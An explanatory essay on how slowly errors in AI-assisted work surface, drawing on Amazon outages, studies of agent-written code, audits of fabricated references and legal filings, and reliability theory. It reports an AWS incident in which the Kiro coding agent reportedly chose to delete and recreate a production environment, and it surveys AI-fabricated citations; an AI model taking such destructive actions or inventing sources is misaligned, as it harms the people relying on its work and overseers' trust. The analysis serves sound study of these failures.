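Outages are the easiest failures to notice, but people may still disagree about the cause. In early March 2026, Amazon's website and shopping app had outages that lasted almost six hours, according to Heise's *AI coding tools caused outages at Amazon*. Customers could not buy anything or look up prices or their own data. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report of four high-severity incidents on the retail site in one week.

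On 10 March Amazon used its regular weekly meeting on retail technology to investigate the outages, and required the engineers involved to attend. The Financial Times had seen the briefing note, and its report, carried by Ars Technica as *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), quotes the note as describing a "trend of incidents" in recent months. The note listed several common features, including "Gen-AI assisted changes" and a "high blast radius", meaning that each mistake affected a large part of the business. One contributing factor it listed was new uses of generative AI, for which the company had not yet fully worked out safeguards.

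Heise reports that Amazon officially attributed the early March outage to a faulty software update. Press accounts differ on AI's role in the incidents. Heise interprets the Financial Times as saying that AI-generated changes triggered the problems, while Fortune (2026) attributes only some of the outages to AI coding features. A day later, Roytburg wrote in Fortune that an AI agent had taken "inaccurate advice" from an old wiki.

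These accounts can all be true, since a software update may be faulty because someone followed an agent's bad advice. But they point to different faults. If the agent repeated an outdated wiki page, Amazon needs to correct the page, which could also mislead a human engineer. If the agent wrote bad code from good information, correcting the wiki won't help. The quoted parts of the note support a connection between AI-assisted changes and the outages, but not that AI caused all of them. Amazon first responded by requiring experienced engineers to approve AI-assisted changes.

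Amazon had already disputed a similar story about its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times about a 13-hour interruption in December 2025. According to The Decoder's summary of their account, engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make certain changes, and Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

Amazon replied publicly that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and that any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same problem. It said the event affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud costs, in one of its 39 regions. GeekWire reports that Amazon acknowledged the disruption but denied a flaw in the AI tool.

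Both sides may be partly right, because the access controls explain how Kiro was able to delete the environment but, if the newspaper's sources are correct, not why it did. Amazon also said it had received no customer inquiries about the interruption. So even a failure that lasts for hours may produce no user reports, and engineers who relied on them would have missed this one.

### A year of merged code, followed line by line

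Most defects never cause a website outage or make the news. Projects seldom record who first noticed a defect or when, but they keep every *commit*, a saved set of changes with a short message about its purpose. Researchers can therefore measure the time from the merge to the commit that fixed the defect, which is the exposure lag plus the time it took to write the fix.

Companies tend to judge coding agents by how much code they produce. In a survey by New Relic, which sells monitoring software, 67% of more than 200 technology decision-makers said coding agents write over half of the code their organisation produces each week. This figure is self-reported opinion and doesn't measure how the code fares after merging. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, cite the survey as an example of this gap, then follow every line that people and agents added to 182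 open-source repositories (stores of a project's code and its history) from 1 May 2025 to 31 May 2026.

The study covered active projects with sustained use of agents, and counted a commit as an agent's work if its author name, email or signature matched a known agent. Code that a developer pasted from a chatbot therefore counts as human, which probably makes agent and human code look more alike than they are. The study checked whether a later commit had changed or removed each line, and classified that commit by purpose. "Corrective" commits fix bugs or security holes, or undo an earlier change. Other commits add features, tidy the code or update its documentation.

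Xia and Miller used *hazard ratios* to compare agent-written lines with human-written lines in the same repository, adjusting for file type. A hazard ratio measures how much more likely an event is at any moment in one group than in the other, and a ratio of 1 means no difference. The method accounts for lines that nobody had changed by the end of the study.

For changes of any kind, the ratio was 1.11 (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.45), so developers may have changed agent lines slightly less often than human lines, or considerably more often. For bug fixes, the ratio was 1.49 (1.05 to 2.12). Within 180 days of merging, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines. Fixes came fastest in the first few weeks for both groups, and the gap between them also opened early.

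Developers fix only the bugs that someone finds, so the higher rate could mean that agent code has more faults or that maintainers look at it more closely. The line counts are also a rough measure of defects. A developer who fixes a bug may rewrite harmless lines around it, which the method counts. If the fault is a missing check, the developer may only add a new line, and the method then counts nothing.

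Xia and Miller also ran automatic scanners on the code before and after each commit, so these results don't depend on who was looking for defects. Agents introduced 1.14 times as many security warnings per line of source code as people did, and 1.51 times as many severe ones. For known vulnerabilities in outside components, the ratios were 1.10 overall and 1.15 for severe ones. Some of these warnings may be false alarms.

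The data don't show whether developers are fixing these weaknesses as fast as agents introduce them. The hazard ratio for security fixes was 1.20, below the 1.51 for severe warnings, which might mean there is a backlog of undiscovered holes. But the interval around 1.20 runs from 0.82 to 1.75, which is too wide to tell whether there is a backlog, or even whether agent code gets more security fixes than human code.

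Agent code did much worse in some projects than in others, and Xia and Miller tested six project features that might explain this. Only the share of changes merged without any review had a statistically significant link. For each additional 10 percentage points of unreviewed merges, developers changed agent lines roughly 6% more often relative to human lines in the same project. This counts all changes, not just bug fixes. The result only narrowly reached significance, and the six features together explained 6% of the variation between projects. Developers rushing to build a young project may both skip reviews and rewrite code often, so the link is weak evidence that more review would help.

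Xia and Miller interpret this as a sign that reviewers are under strain. Agents can now write code faster than people can read it, so reviewers have to work faster, skip changes or hand the job to another AI system. This explanation is plausible, but Xia and Miller acknowledge that they did not directly measure the mismatch between writing and reading speed.

Xia and Miller also compared each project with itself from month to month. When agents' share of the code was 10 percentage points higher at the end of one month, the odds that a commit in the next month was a fix were about 8% higher. For a project where 20% of commits were fixes, that would raise the share to a little over 21%. The increase was about the same for commits by human developers alone, so it did not come only from agents fixing their own code. Xia and Miller list two controls, the number of commits and each project's usual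 level of fixing. If projects were also fixing more bugs over the year for unrelated reasons, that could explain part of the link.

### Why another team got a different answer

Other studies of merged AI code have reached conflicting conclusions. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) examined how much of the disagreement came from differences in measurement. The researchers tracked 854,139 lines that agents and people had added to 215 open-source repositories before August 2025, following them to the end of that year, and ran 88 versions of the analysis. The versions differed in defensible choices, such as whether to give equal weight to each line or to each *pull request* (a proposal to merge a set of changes).

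One group of agents consisted of GitHub Copilot, OpenAI Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, which developers supervise to varying degrees. In 24 of the 44 analyses of this group, agent code lasted longer than human code before anyone changed it. In 19 there was no significant difference, and in one, developers changed agent code sooner. The choice of method affected the size of the effect but hardly affected its direction, and most of the effect came from Copilot.

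Devin, which takes on whole tasks with less supervision, was the only agent in the other group. Developers changed its code sooner than human code in 15 of 22 analyses across all the repositories, when each line counted as an independent observation. But one commit that reformats a file can change a thousand lines, and counting each line as separate evidence makes the result look far more certain than it is. When Rahman and colleagues allowed for this by grouping lines from the same repository, only 3 of the 15 findings remained, about as many as they got by shuffling the labels at random.

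A single pull request contained 41.7% of Devin's lines. Devin's code seemed to last slightly longer than human code or not as long, depending on whether the analysis gave equal weight to each line or to each pull request. When the analysis grouped lines by repository, none of the 22 comparisons between Devin's code and human code in the same repositories showed a significant difference. But only 31 repositories contained both kinds of code, so the comparisons would have detected a difference only if developers changed Devin's code more than three times as often as human code, or less than a third as often.

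The share of lines that developers changed varied widely between projects. In one, they changed 17% of the lines written by supervised agents and 93% of those written by humans. In another, they changed 73% of the agent lines and 1% of the human lines, although that project had only 30 agent lines. A company that looked at just one of its own projects could easily misjudge coding agents in general.

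Rahman and colleagues then applied Xia and Miller's design to their own data as closely as they could. The table gives hazard ratios for lines written by agents compared with lines written by humans in the same repositories.

| Study and method of classifying commits | Any later change | Corrective changes |
|---|---|---|
| Xia and Miller, rules with an AI model for unclear cases | 1.11 (not significant) | 1.49 (significant) |
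| Rahman and colleagues, mainly keyword rules | 0.92 (not significant) | 0.68 (not significant) |
| Rahman and colleagues, language models | 0.92 (not significant) | 1.37 (not significant) |

The two teams agree that there is no clear overall difference. Changing only how commits are classified moves the estimate for corrective changes from well below 1 to well above it.

This can happen because commit messages don't reliably describe what the commits did. One message in the data begins with "fix:" and describes a fix for a failing workflow, but the commit restyled code. Keyword rules classify it as a bug fix, while two of the three language models that Rahman and colleagues tried classified it as an improvement. All three models rejected the rules' "corrective" label on 584 commits, but they all applied that label against the rules on only 57. If such mistakes are more common among commits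 that changed human lines, they make human code appear to need more fixing, which lowers the ratio.

Rahman, Begoug and Shihab had come across a cruder version of the problem in *Will It Survive?* (2026), their earlier study of largely the same code. The keywords for security work included "auth", which a program that also matched parts of words found inside "Co-authored-by", a line that agents add to their commits. Matching parts of words put 29.7% of the commits that changed agent code into the category for tests and security, compared with 18.8% for human code. Matching only whole words reduced the shares to 3.9% and 3.5%.

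Rahman and colleagues labelled 618 commits by hand to find out which classification to trust. They measured agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The keyword rules scored 0.38 against the hand labels, and the language models scored 0.69 to 0.71. Two people who labelled some of the same commits scored 0.68 against each other, so the models are about as reliable as a second person, though many cases are still disputed.

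This makes the 1.37 more credible than the 0.68, and 1.37 is fairly close to Xia and Miller's 1.49. Their rules also seem to have been better than the re-run's, since they scored 0.94 against one author's labels on 100 commits. So the re-run doesn't show that their result was wrong, but it doesn't confirm it either, because the 1.37 could easily have arisen by chance. The re-run also used older code, while Xia and Miller's study covers almost another year of agents' work.

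Rahman and colleagues instead estimated what share of the commits that changed each kind of code were bug fixes. After correcting for the models' errors, they put it at about 25% for supervised agents, 26% for Devin and 23% for people, with wide, overlapping margins of error. They conclude that their data show neither more nor less fixing of agent code than of human code. A moderately higher rate of bug fixes for agent code is still a reasonable guess, mainly because of Xia and Miller's larger study, but it needs a replication with hand-checked labels.

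The two studies also differ on who changes the code. Rahman and colleagues found that people made 87.7% of the commits that changed agent-written code. In Xia and Miller's data, agents made close to half of the bug-fix changes to agent-written lines. Part of the gap may arise because one study counts commits and the other counts lines, and part because one covers a later period. Neither figure shows who discovered the problem, since a developer may notice a failure and ask an agent to fix it.

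An early change to new code may continue the original work rather than fix an error. When Devin changed its own code, it typically did so within three days of the merge. In a sample of 20 such changes, 14 were part of the original piece of work, such as the next step of the same feature. Counting every early change as a defect would therefore include much of this ordinary work.

### Whether anyone can tell at the merge

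If reviewers could predict which code would need changing, they could focus on it before the merge. In their earlier study, Rahman and colleagues trained models on the words in 6,661 files that agents had written or edited, to predict which files a later commit would touch.

The best models scored about 0.70 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A much simpler model using only the file's size and the number of recent changes to it scored 0.78. The content of the new code added nothing useful to those two measures. Developers keep changing large, frequently edited files, whatever the code in them looks like.

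Predictions for single lines were close to useless. The researchers ranked the lines in each file by how strongly their words suggested a later change. Developers later changed 36.7% of the top tenth, compared with 30.1% expected for lines chosen at random and 39.7% for the longest lines. Timing was also hard to predict. The models chose between a day, a week, a month and longer, and scored 0.31, compared with 0.25 for random guessing.

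Even these modest scores are for predicting changes of any kind, most of which do not fix a fault. A file may change often because the project is growing, while a file that rarely changes may contain a serious error that nobody has triggered. A reviewer who followed the better model would mostly give extra attention to files that developers would soon reread anyway.

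## What delay hides and how much it slows repair

Reviewers can barely predict which merged code will need fixing, so developers learn about most remaining faults when someone notices a failure. A count of noticed failures leaves out errors that will surface later and so wait longer for repair, as well as errors that nobody will ever notice or repair. Both groups can be large.

### Surfaced, waiting and never noticed

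Suppose an organisation approves *r* outputs a week and a share *q* of them are wrong. A share *p* of the wrong ones eventually surface. Let *F*(*u*) be the fraction of these that surface within *u* weeks of approval. By week *t*, an output approved in week *s* has had *t* − *s* weeks to surface. Adding up over all approval dates gives:

failures surfaced by week *t* = *q* × *r* × *p* × ∫₀ᵗ *F*(*u*) d*u*

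For a made-up example, let *r* be 1,000, *q* 2% and *p* 0.5. Let the exposure lag be exponential with a mean of eight weeks, so that an error that will eventually surface has the same chance of doing so each week, however long it has already gone unnoticed. The integral is then *t* − 8(1 − e^(−*t*/8)), which is about 18.3 at week 26. Ten of each week's 20 wrong outputs will eventually surface, so about 183 have surfaced by week 26.

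| Week | Wrong outputs approved | Surfaced | Will surface later | Never will | Apparent error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80 | 9 | 31 | 40 | 0.2% |
| 13 | 260 | 66 | 64 | 130 | 0.5% |
| 26 | 520 | 183 | 77 | 260 | 0.7% |
| 52 | 1,040 | 440 | 80 | 520 | 0.8% |
| 104 | 2,080 | 960 | 80 | 1,040 | 0.9% |

After half a year, the organisation knows of 183 errors in 26,000 outputs and may believe that its error rate is 0.7%, when it is 2%. The apparent rate rises more than fourfold over two years although the quality of the work never changes, so a manager who watched only this figure would think the system was getting worse.

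Comparing batches on the same day leads to the opposite mistake. At week 26, about 38 errors have surfaced in work from the first four weeks and fewer than nine in work from the latest four. If the organisation had switched to a new AI model at week 22, the new model would seem to have cut errors by more than three quarters, even if it was no better than the old one.

The number of errors waiting to surface levels off at 80, because ten are added each week and they take eight weeks on average to surface. The number that will never surface keeps growing by ten a week, and after two years it is thirteen times as large.

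### Why "no complaint yet" does not mean "correct"

Statisticians call a record *censored* if observation ends before the event has happened. They know only that the lag before the event is longer than the time they watched. An approved output without complaints is a censored record, but it may also be correct and have no error to surface.

Advertisers have a similar problem, because some customers buy days or weeks after they click on an advertisement. A model trained to predict sales will underestimate them, especially from recent clicks, if every click without a sale so far is treated as a failure. Olivier Chapelle's *Modeling Delayed Feedback in Display Advertising* (2014) addresses this by fitting two models together, one for whether a click ever leads to a sale and one for how long the sale takes. A month without a sale is then much stronger evidence of failure than an hour without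 one.

This method only partly carries over to errors. After a long enough wait, a customer who hasn't bought can correctly be counted as a lost sale, but an output that nobody has complained about may still be wrong. In the example above, a newly approved output has a 2% chance of being wrong. If nobody complains, that chance falls to about 1.4% after eight weeks and just over 1% after 26 weeks, but it never falls below 1% because some errors are never noticed.

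If the organisation knows how long errors take to surface, it can correct for the delay. Dividing the 183 surfaced errors by 18.3 weeks of output gives a rate of 1%, which is *q* times *p*. But the rate would also be 1% if 10% of outputs were wrong and only a tenth of the errors ever surfaced. There would then be 2,600 wrong outputs after 26 weeks instead of 520, with the same complaints.

To tell these cases apart, someone has to check outputs that nobody has complained about. In the example, a thorough check of 1,000 randomly chosen old outputs would find about 20 errors, about ten of them already known. That would put *p* at around 0.5, though with so few errors anything from 0.3 to 0.7 would be plausible. The check has to be better than the original review, or it will miss many of the same errors.

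### What audits of accepted papers have found

The largest checks of this kind have looked for fabricated references in scientific papers. Editors and peer reviewers had accepted many of these papers, and unlike in a lawsuit, there was no opponent with a reason to look up each reference.

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues searched 2.5 million articles in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers, published between January 2023 and mid-February 2026. They checked 97.1 million references and found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 articles, according to *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references*, an announcement by the University of Eastern Finland, which employs a co-author. One article had 18 fabricated references out of 30. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports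 that the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

When Topaz's team did the audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected articles and had acted on only about 45. This suggests that *p* is low for fabricated references, but a reader may have noticed a false reference and said nothing, or complained to a journal that had yet to respond. Some of the articles were only weeks old, so the 98.4% is a censored figure and should fall with time.

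Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references from three preprint servers and PubMed Central. They looked for titles that matched nothing in the main scholarly databases. Because those databases lack some real works, they counted only the unmatched titles in excess of the rate before AI writing tools became common. They estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 fabricated references in 2025, assuming the trend up to August continued through the end of the year.

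They checked the published versions of 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references and found that 85.3% of the fabricated references were still there. Journal editing and peer review therefore removed at most about 15%, and authors may have cut some of those for unrelated reasons. But if some of the unmatched references were real works missing from the databases, journals had no reason to remove them, and the true catch rate would be higher. They also estimated that 78.8% of non-existent references got through moderation on arXiv, a large preprint server whose moderators don't systematically check references.

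The two audits' estimates of how common fabricated references are differ by a factor of more than 40, although both draw on the same archive. Zhao and colleagues put the rate in PubMed Central at 0.27% of references by August 2025. Their sample has about 51 references per paper, which gives one fabricated reference for every seven papers. Topaz's figures for 2025 imply roughly one for every 320 papers, assuming that affected papers that year averaged as many fabrications as affected papers across the whole audit.

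Much of the gap probably comes from differences in what each team could detect. Topaz's team checked only references with a digital identifier that leads to a record, which excluded about 23% of references. An invented paper usually has no record of its own, so many fabrications may be in that 23%. Practical Neurology notes that the team estimated how many of its detections were correct but not how many fabrications it missed. Zhao's team counted unmatched titles, so it could have overcounted if authors have begun to cite more real sources that the databases lack.

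Conference papers in computer science show a similar spread. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses a scan of 4,841 papers accepted at the 2025 NeurIPS machine learning conference. GPTZero, which sells AI detection tools, ran the scan and found 100 fabricated references in 53 papers, about 1%. Three to five experts had reviewed each of those 53 papers. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, found at least two likely fabrications in roughly one in twenty papers from the same conference. They also counted real titles with largely wrong author lists. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education research, includes one such reference, in which every listed author was wrong. Zhao's method checks only titles, so it would count that reference as real.

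False alarms also affect these figures. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested five checking tools on 104 hand-verified references. RefChecker, the tool behind *Phantom References*, found 32 of the 33 problematic references but also flagged 36 of the 71 good ones. The conference audit probably had far fewer false alarms because it ignored minor discrepancies and searched the web again for unresolved cases. Its total is still an estimate.

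Whether an error of this kind surfaces depends largely on whether anyone looks for it. Russinovich and colleagues scanned one set of conference papers for about four cents a paper. Badalova and Mayr report that the organisers of ACL 2026, a language technology conference, checked the final versions of accepted papers and found references to non-existent work in more than 100 of them. An audit can therefore raise *p* long after approval and reveal years of errors in one week.

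Waiting can make the search harder, though. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries in Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, that match no real publication and exist only because other papers cite them. Someone who looks up an invented title may find such an entry and take it as confirmation that the paper exists. The method Zhao and colleagues used accepts a reference if Google Scholar shows several papers citing the same title, so it may miss the fabrications that are cited most often.

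No comparable audit of ordinary court filings seems to exist. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, a page from the legal software company Clio, divides about 955 documented American cases by the roughly 40 million cases filed since January 2023 and gets a rate of 0.002%. Clio acknowledges that this includes only errors that someone caught, and that many of the 40 million cases involved no AI. The rate is closer to the formula's *q* times *p* than to *q*.

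In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Just on One Day—Last Friday—Six Courts Issued Opinions* (2026), Eugene Volokh, a law professor who follows these cases, lists several reasons a fabricated citation may go uncounted. A court may miss it, or notice it and say nothing. Even if the judge mentions it, the ruling may never reach the legal database Volokh searches, because most state trial courts issue no detailed written order. In the Los Angeles Times article *How a custody fight over an old dog* (2026), he says thousands may be going unnoticed. In that custody fight, one lawyer cited two invented cases. The opposing firm missed them and repeated them in its own filings, including a draft order that the judge signed.

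### What a higher volume changes

The first warning can come early even when the average lag is long. In the example with 1,000 outputs a week, the average lag is eight weeks, but the expected number of surfaced failures reaches one after about 1.3 weeks, because with 20 errors a week, a few will surface much sooner than average.

A rare fault is slow to surface mainly because it produces few errors, so a shorter lag would hardly help. If a fault produces one wrong output a year and half of its errors surface, the expected number of surfaced errors reaches one only after about 112 weeks. The fault takes 104 weeks to produce two wrong outputs, and the average lag adds only eight.

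Greater volume also means more damage before the first warning, even though the warning comes sooner. Suppose a fault spoils one output in a thousand. At 1,000 outputs a week, the expected number of surfaced failures reaches one after about 6.4 weeks, when the fault has spoiled six or seven outputs. At 100,000 outputs a week, it reaches one after about four days, when the fault has spoiled about 57. When volume is high, the number of wrong outputs before the first warning grows roughly with the square root of volume.

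### A limit on the failure rate after repairs

In *A Conservative Theory for Long-Term Reliability-Growth Prediction* (1996), Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield derived an upper limit on how often a system should still fail after a period of use and repair. Suppose the system starts with *N* faults, and engineers remove each one as soon as it first causes a failure. Let λ be the average number of failures a fault causes per week while present.

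The chance that the fault has caused no failure in *T* weeks of operation, and so is still there, is e^(−λ*T*). Its expected contribution to the failure rate after *T* weeks is therefore λe^(−λ*T*). This is small if λ is high, because engineers have almost certainly removed the fault, and also if λ is very low, because the fault rarely causes a failure. The contribution is largest when λ is 1/*T*, at 1/(e*T*), so the expected failure rate from all *N* faults is at most *N*/(e*T*).

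An engineer can use this limit without knowing how often any particular fault causes a failure. The limit also shows which remaining faults cause the most trouble at each stage. After two years of use, they are the ones that cause a failure about once every two years.

The same steps extend the limit to late repairs, though this extension is derived here and is not a result from Bishop and Bloomfield's paper. If engineers remove a fault *L* weeks after its first failure, the fault is still there at week *T* if it caused no failure before week *T* − *L*. Its contribution is λe^(−λ(*T* − *L*)), and the limit becomes *N*/(e(*T* − *L*)) once *T* is greater than *L*. If each failure surfaces with probability *p*, engineers have to wait for the first one that does, and the limit becomes *N*/(e*p*(*T* − *L*)).

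| 50 initial faults, after 104 weeks | Limit on failures per week | One failure every |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate repair, every failure surfaces | 0.18 | 5.7 weeks |
| Repair after 8 weeks, every failure surfaces | 0.19 | 5.2 weeks |
| Repair after 52 weeks, every failure surfaces | 0.35 | 2.8 weeks |
| Repair after 8 weeks, half of failures surface | 0.38 | 2.6 weeks |
| Repair after 8 weeks, a tenth of failures surface | 1.92 | 0.5 weeks |

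Over two years, a delay of eight weeks raises the limit by only 8%, and this effect shrinks the longer the system runs, whereas a low *p* multiplies the limit by the same factor however long it runs. An organisation that has to choose between repairing faults faster and noticing more failures should therefore usually choose to notice more failures, at least for a system it will keep for years. The limit doesn't apply to any faults whose failures never surface, because engineers never learn that those faults exist.

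### When the assumptions fail

The limit assumes that every repair works and that neither repairs nor other changes add faults. But developers of most active software projects add code every week, and each addition may bring new faults. *N* then grows along with *T*, and the failure rate may never fall.

It is also unclear what *N* means for a language model. An engineer can locate and remove faults in ordinary software one at a time. A model's tendency to invent citations doesn't come from a single faulty line, and correcting one invented citation doesn't prevent the next. The limit therefore applies more naturally to the software and office routines around a model than to the model itself.

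The way people use the system also has to stay the same, since a fault that was harmless in one task may cause constant failures in another. With AI products, this can change without any decision by the user. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 requests for legal documents to eight successive default models of the free version of ChatGPT, and checked more than 8,000 citations. The newer models cited more cases per document. GPT-3.5 mostly cited famous decisions, which had been cited a median of more than 500 times, while for GPT-4o models the median was as low as 105. Obscure cases are harder to verify, so the exposure lag may grow as well.

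The same experiment shows that a new model can bring back a failure that had become rare. About 25% of the citations from the GPT-3.5 models were fabricated. The rate fell to 1.23% with the best GPT-4o version, from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, released in November 2025. OpenAI has released newer models since, so these figures don't describe its current products.

If each new model has its own faults, *T* restarts from zero with every replacement, and delay matters much more. Suppose a company replaces its model every 26 weeks, each version has 50 faults, and repairs take eight weeks. Just before each replacement, when the limit is lowest, it is still about one failure a week, 44% more than with immediate repair. If the company kept one version for two years, the limit would fall to 0.19 failures a week. Replacement can still be worthwhile if the new model has far fewer faults,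 but users can't assume that years of fixes to the old version will carry over.

### Faults too rare to find by waiting

In *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (1984), Edward Adams of IBM used records of failures in the company's software to estimate that about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running on a single machine. A customer who ran the software for ten years had about a 0.2% chance of encountering any particular one of them. IBM could find such faults only because it had many customers. Across 10,000 machines, each fault would cause about two failures a year.

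Most of the failures customers experienced came from a small number of faults that caused failures much more often. Adams therefore argued that customers gain most from installing fixes for those few faults in advance. A fix for a fault that causes a failure about once in 5,000 years of use offers almost no benefit to one customer, and it might break something else.

When a single failure could be disastrous, a long record without failures proves little about a system. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini considered an observer who knows only that a system has run for *t* hours without failing. If the observer initially treats every failure rate as equally plausible, the system's chance of running another *s* hours without failing is *t*/(*t* + *s*). After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is a 50% chance of another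 1,000. For a 90% chance, the observer would need a record nine times as long as the period ahead.

Civil aircraft regulators have used a target of one catastrophic failure per billion hours for some systems. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so no single system can run long enough to demonstrate that. Many copies running at once can build up the hours faster, but only if they all run the same version under similar conditions. Such systems may be safe enough, but Littlewood and Strigini argued that operation and testing alone can't show it, so engineers need other strong evidence.

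Their calculation assumes that observers see every failure. If only a fraction *p* of failures surface, the chance of *s* more hours without failure after *t* quiet hours is *pt*/(*pt* + *s*). When half surface, 1,000 quiet hours imply a one in three chance of another 1,000 without failure. A delay weakens the evidence further, because the most recent hours may contain failures that nobody has noticed yet.

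### Learning while the answers are late

A learning system also has to keep making decisions while it waits for the results of earlier ones. In *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) give the example of a program that chooses web advertisements and, after showing one, has to choose many more before it receives data on whether the first user clicked. They measure the program's loss by *regret*, which is how much less it earns than it would have earned with the best fixed strategy, chosen in hindsight.

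How much delay hurts a learner depends on its environment. Delay adds a limited amount to the regret when outcomes are random but follow the same pattern over time, whereas it multiplies the regret in an adversarial environment, where outcomes may follow any sequence. Hackers who change their methods after every patch, or an AI system that acts strategically, could create such an environment, though an environment can be adversarial without containing an enemy.

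Suppose regret without delay would be the square root of the number of decisions, and each result arrives 99 decisions late. Ignoring constant factors, the mathematical limits on regret are roughly as follows.

| Decisions | No delay | Random environment | Adversarial environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 10,000 |

In the random environment, old results are still useful for the next decision, so the learner mainly loses time at the start. After a million decisions, the delay has raised regret by only about a tenth. In the adversarial environment, a result may be out of date when it arrives, and regret stays ten times as high as it would be without the delay.

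Joulani and colleagues' method for the adversarial case runs many copies of an ordinary learner. Each copy makes one decision, then waits for the result before making another. A delay of 99 decisions requires 100 copies, so each learns from only a hundredth of the experience. Earlier work had shown that no method can do better in the worst case if the delay is fixed and the learner eventually sees how every option would have turned out. Joulani and colleagues don't know whether this also holds when the learner sees only the result of its own choice. A law firm is usually in this position, since it learns how a court received the brief it filed but not how the court would have received a different one.

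These results assume that feedback on every decision arrives eventually. If half of it never arrives, some copies wait forever, and the method needs a new copy for about every second decision. The limit on regret then grows as fast as the number of decisions, so it no longer guarantees that the learner improves. The learner could set a deadline and count any feedback still missing by then as success, but it would then learn to repeat the errors that nobody notices.

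## Which repairs followed, and whether errors fell

People can repair the cause of an error only if they can trace it, and in court cases they often can't name the AI tool involved. In October 2026, Vaquill counted 587 American entries involving a lawyer in Charlotin's database. Only 117 (20%) name a tool, while 321 (55%) list it as "implied" and 145 (25%) as "unidentified". Burton's *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases* quotes Charlotin's definition of "implied", which is that the court suspects AI but no party has confessed to using it. In other cases somebody confessed but did not identify the exact tool.

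The share of cases with a named tool seems to be falling. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* reported a named tool in 34 of 114 cases (30%) in October 2025. If those 34 are among Vaquill's 117, only about 18% of the entries added since name a tool. One likely reason is that judges don't need the name. The lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for it whatever tool wrote it, so a court can punish the lawyer and close the matter without asking which tool it was.

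Even when a lawyer names the product, engineers learn little about the error, because "ChatGPT" could mean any of several models with very different error rates. In *United States v. Czartorski*, a 2025 case in Kentucky, a lawyer said he had researched the cases himself and then asked ChatGPT to highlight favourable arguments in them. Charlotin lists three fabricated cases and two misrepresented ones. To reproduce the failure, OpenAI would need the model version and the full conversation. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a 2026 federal appeal, the lawyer named two legal research products among her sources, and the court did not determine which had produced the errors.

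The named tools can't be ranked by reliability either. About 57 of Vaquill's 117 entries mention ChatGPT or a GPT model, 14 mention Claude, and 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers, but nobody knows how many accurate filings lawyers prepared with each tool. Lawyers may also find it less embarrassing to blame a respected legal product than a free chatbot.

### Correcting the filing

A court can stop a fabricated citation from affecting a case without knowing where the citation came from. In *David v. George Chiala Farms*, a 2025 case in California, the judge admonished the lawyer, noted that later briefs had corrected the errors, and gave no weight to the arguments that had relied on those errors.

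Some corrections make matters worse. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a federal case in Oregon, the side that had cited fake cases deleted them but kept the statements of law they had supposedly supported. According to Vaquill, the court ruled in December 2025 that this did not count as a correction and called it a coverup. The financial penalties came to $110,204.38, the largest American total involving a lawyer in Charlotin's database.

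A brief cites a case to show that a court has accepted a point of law. If the case doesn't exist, there may be no authority for the point. Deleting only the citation leaves the error in place and makes it harder to catch, because an opponent can find out in a minute that a case doesn't exist, but needs real research to refute a claim about the law. A proper repair would have meant finding real authority for each statement or dropping it.

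Readers of the first version also need to know what was wrong with it. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), two lawyers asked the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court to let them correct a filing but did not disclose that they had used AI. The court fined them $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. It said that disclosure and an apology might have led to a lighter penalty, and told lawyers who discover an error to alert the court and their opponents immediately and "disclose its source". If lawyers do this, more entries in the database should include the name of a tool.

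A correction can also introduce new errors. In an Indiana case against the lender Santander, the judge let a self-represented litigant file a "Case Law Verification Index", which contained more fabrications. In a Michigan case the same month, another self-represented litigant relied on a non-existent case that someone had already flagged in the record.

Few courts look for the same fault elsewhere, but a Vermont court that found a false quotation in *LaRoche v. Sterett* made the lawyer file its order in all of his or her pending cases in the state's Superior Court. This gave the judges in those cases a reason to check papers they might otherwise have trusted.

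Legal publishers have made a different repair to limit the spread of errors that courts have already exposed. UNC Law Library reports that Westlaw now adds a notice to decisions that discuss unverified citations, usually within a day or two, and disables the links on those citations. Lexis uses a similar notice and plans to explain what is wrong with each suspect citation. Both services had sometimes linked a fake citation to the real case at that volume and page, which made the citation look genuine. By 5 June 2026, Lexis had labelled 889 decisions and Westlaw 797.

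### Punishing the user

Fines and suspensions are meant to change what lawyers do next time, but most of Vaquill's 587 entries record neither. Charlotin marks 116 of the entries as having led to a professional sanction, and 158 have a dollar figure above $1, with a median of $3,000. The dollar figures mix fines with opponents' costs. In *Lewis v. Eagle County Government*, for example, the fine was $3,000 and the costs were $25,000.

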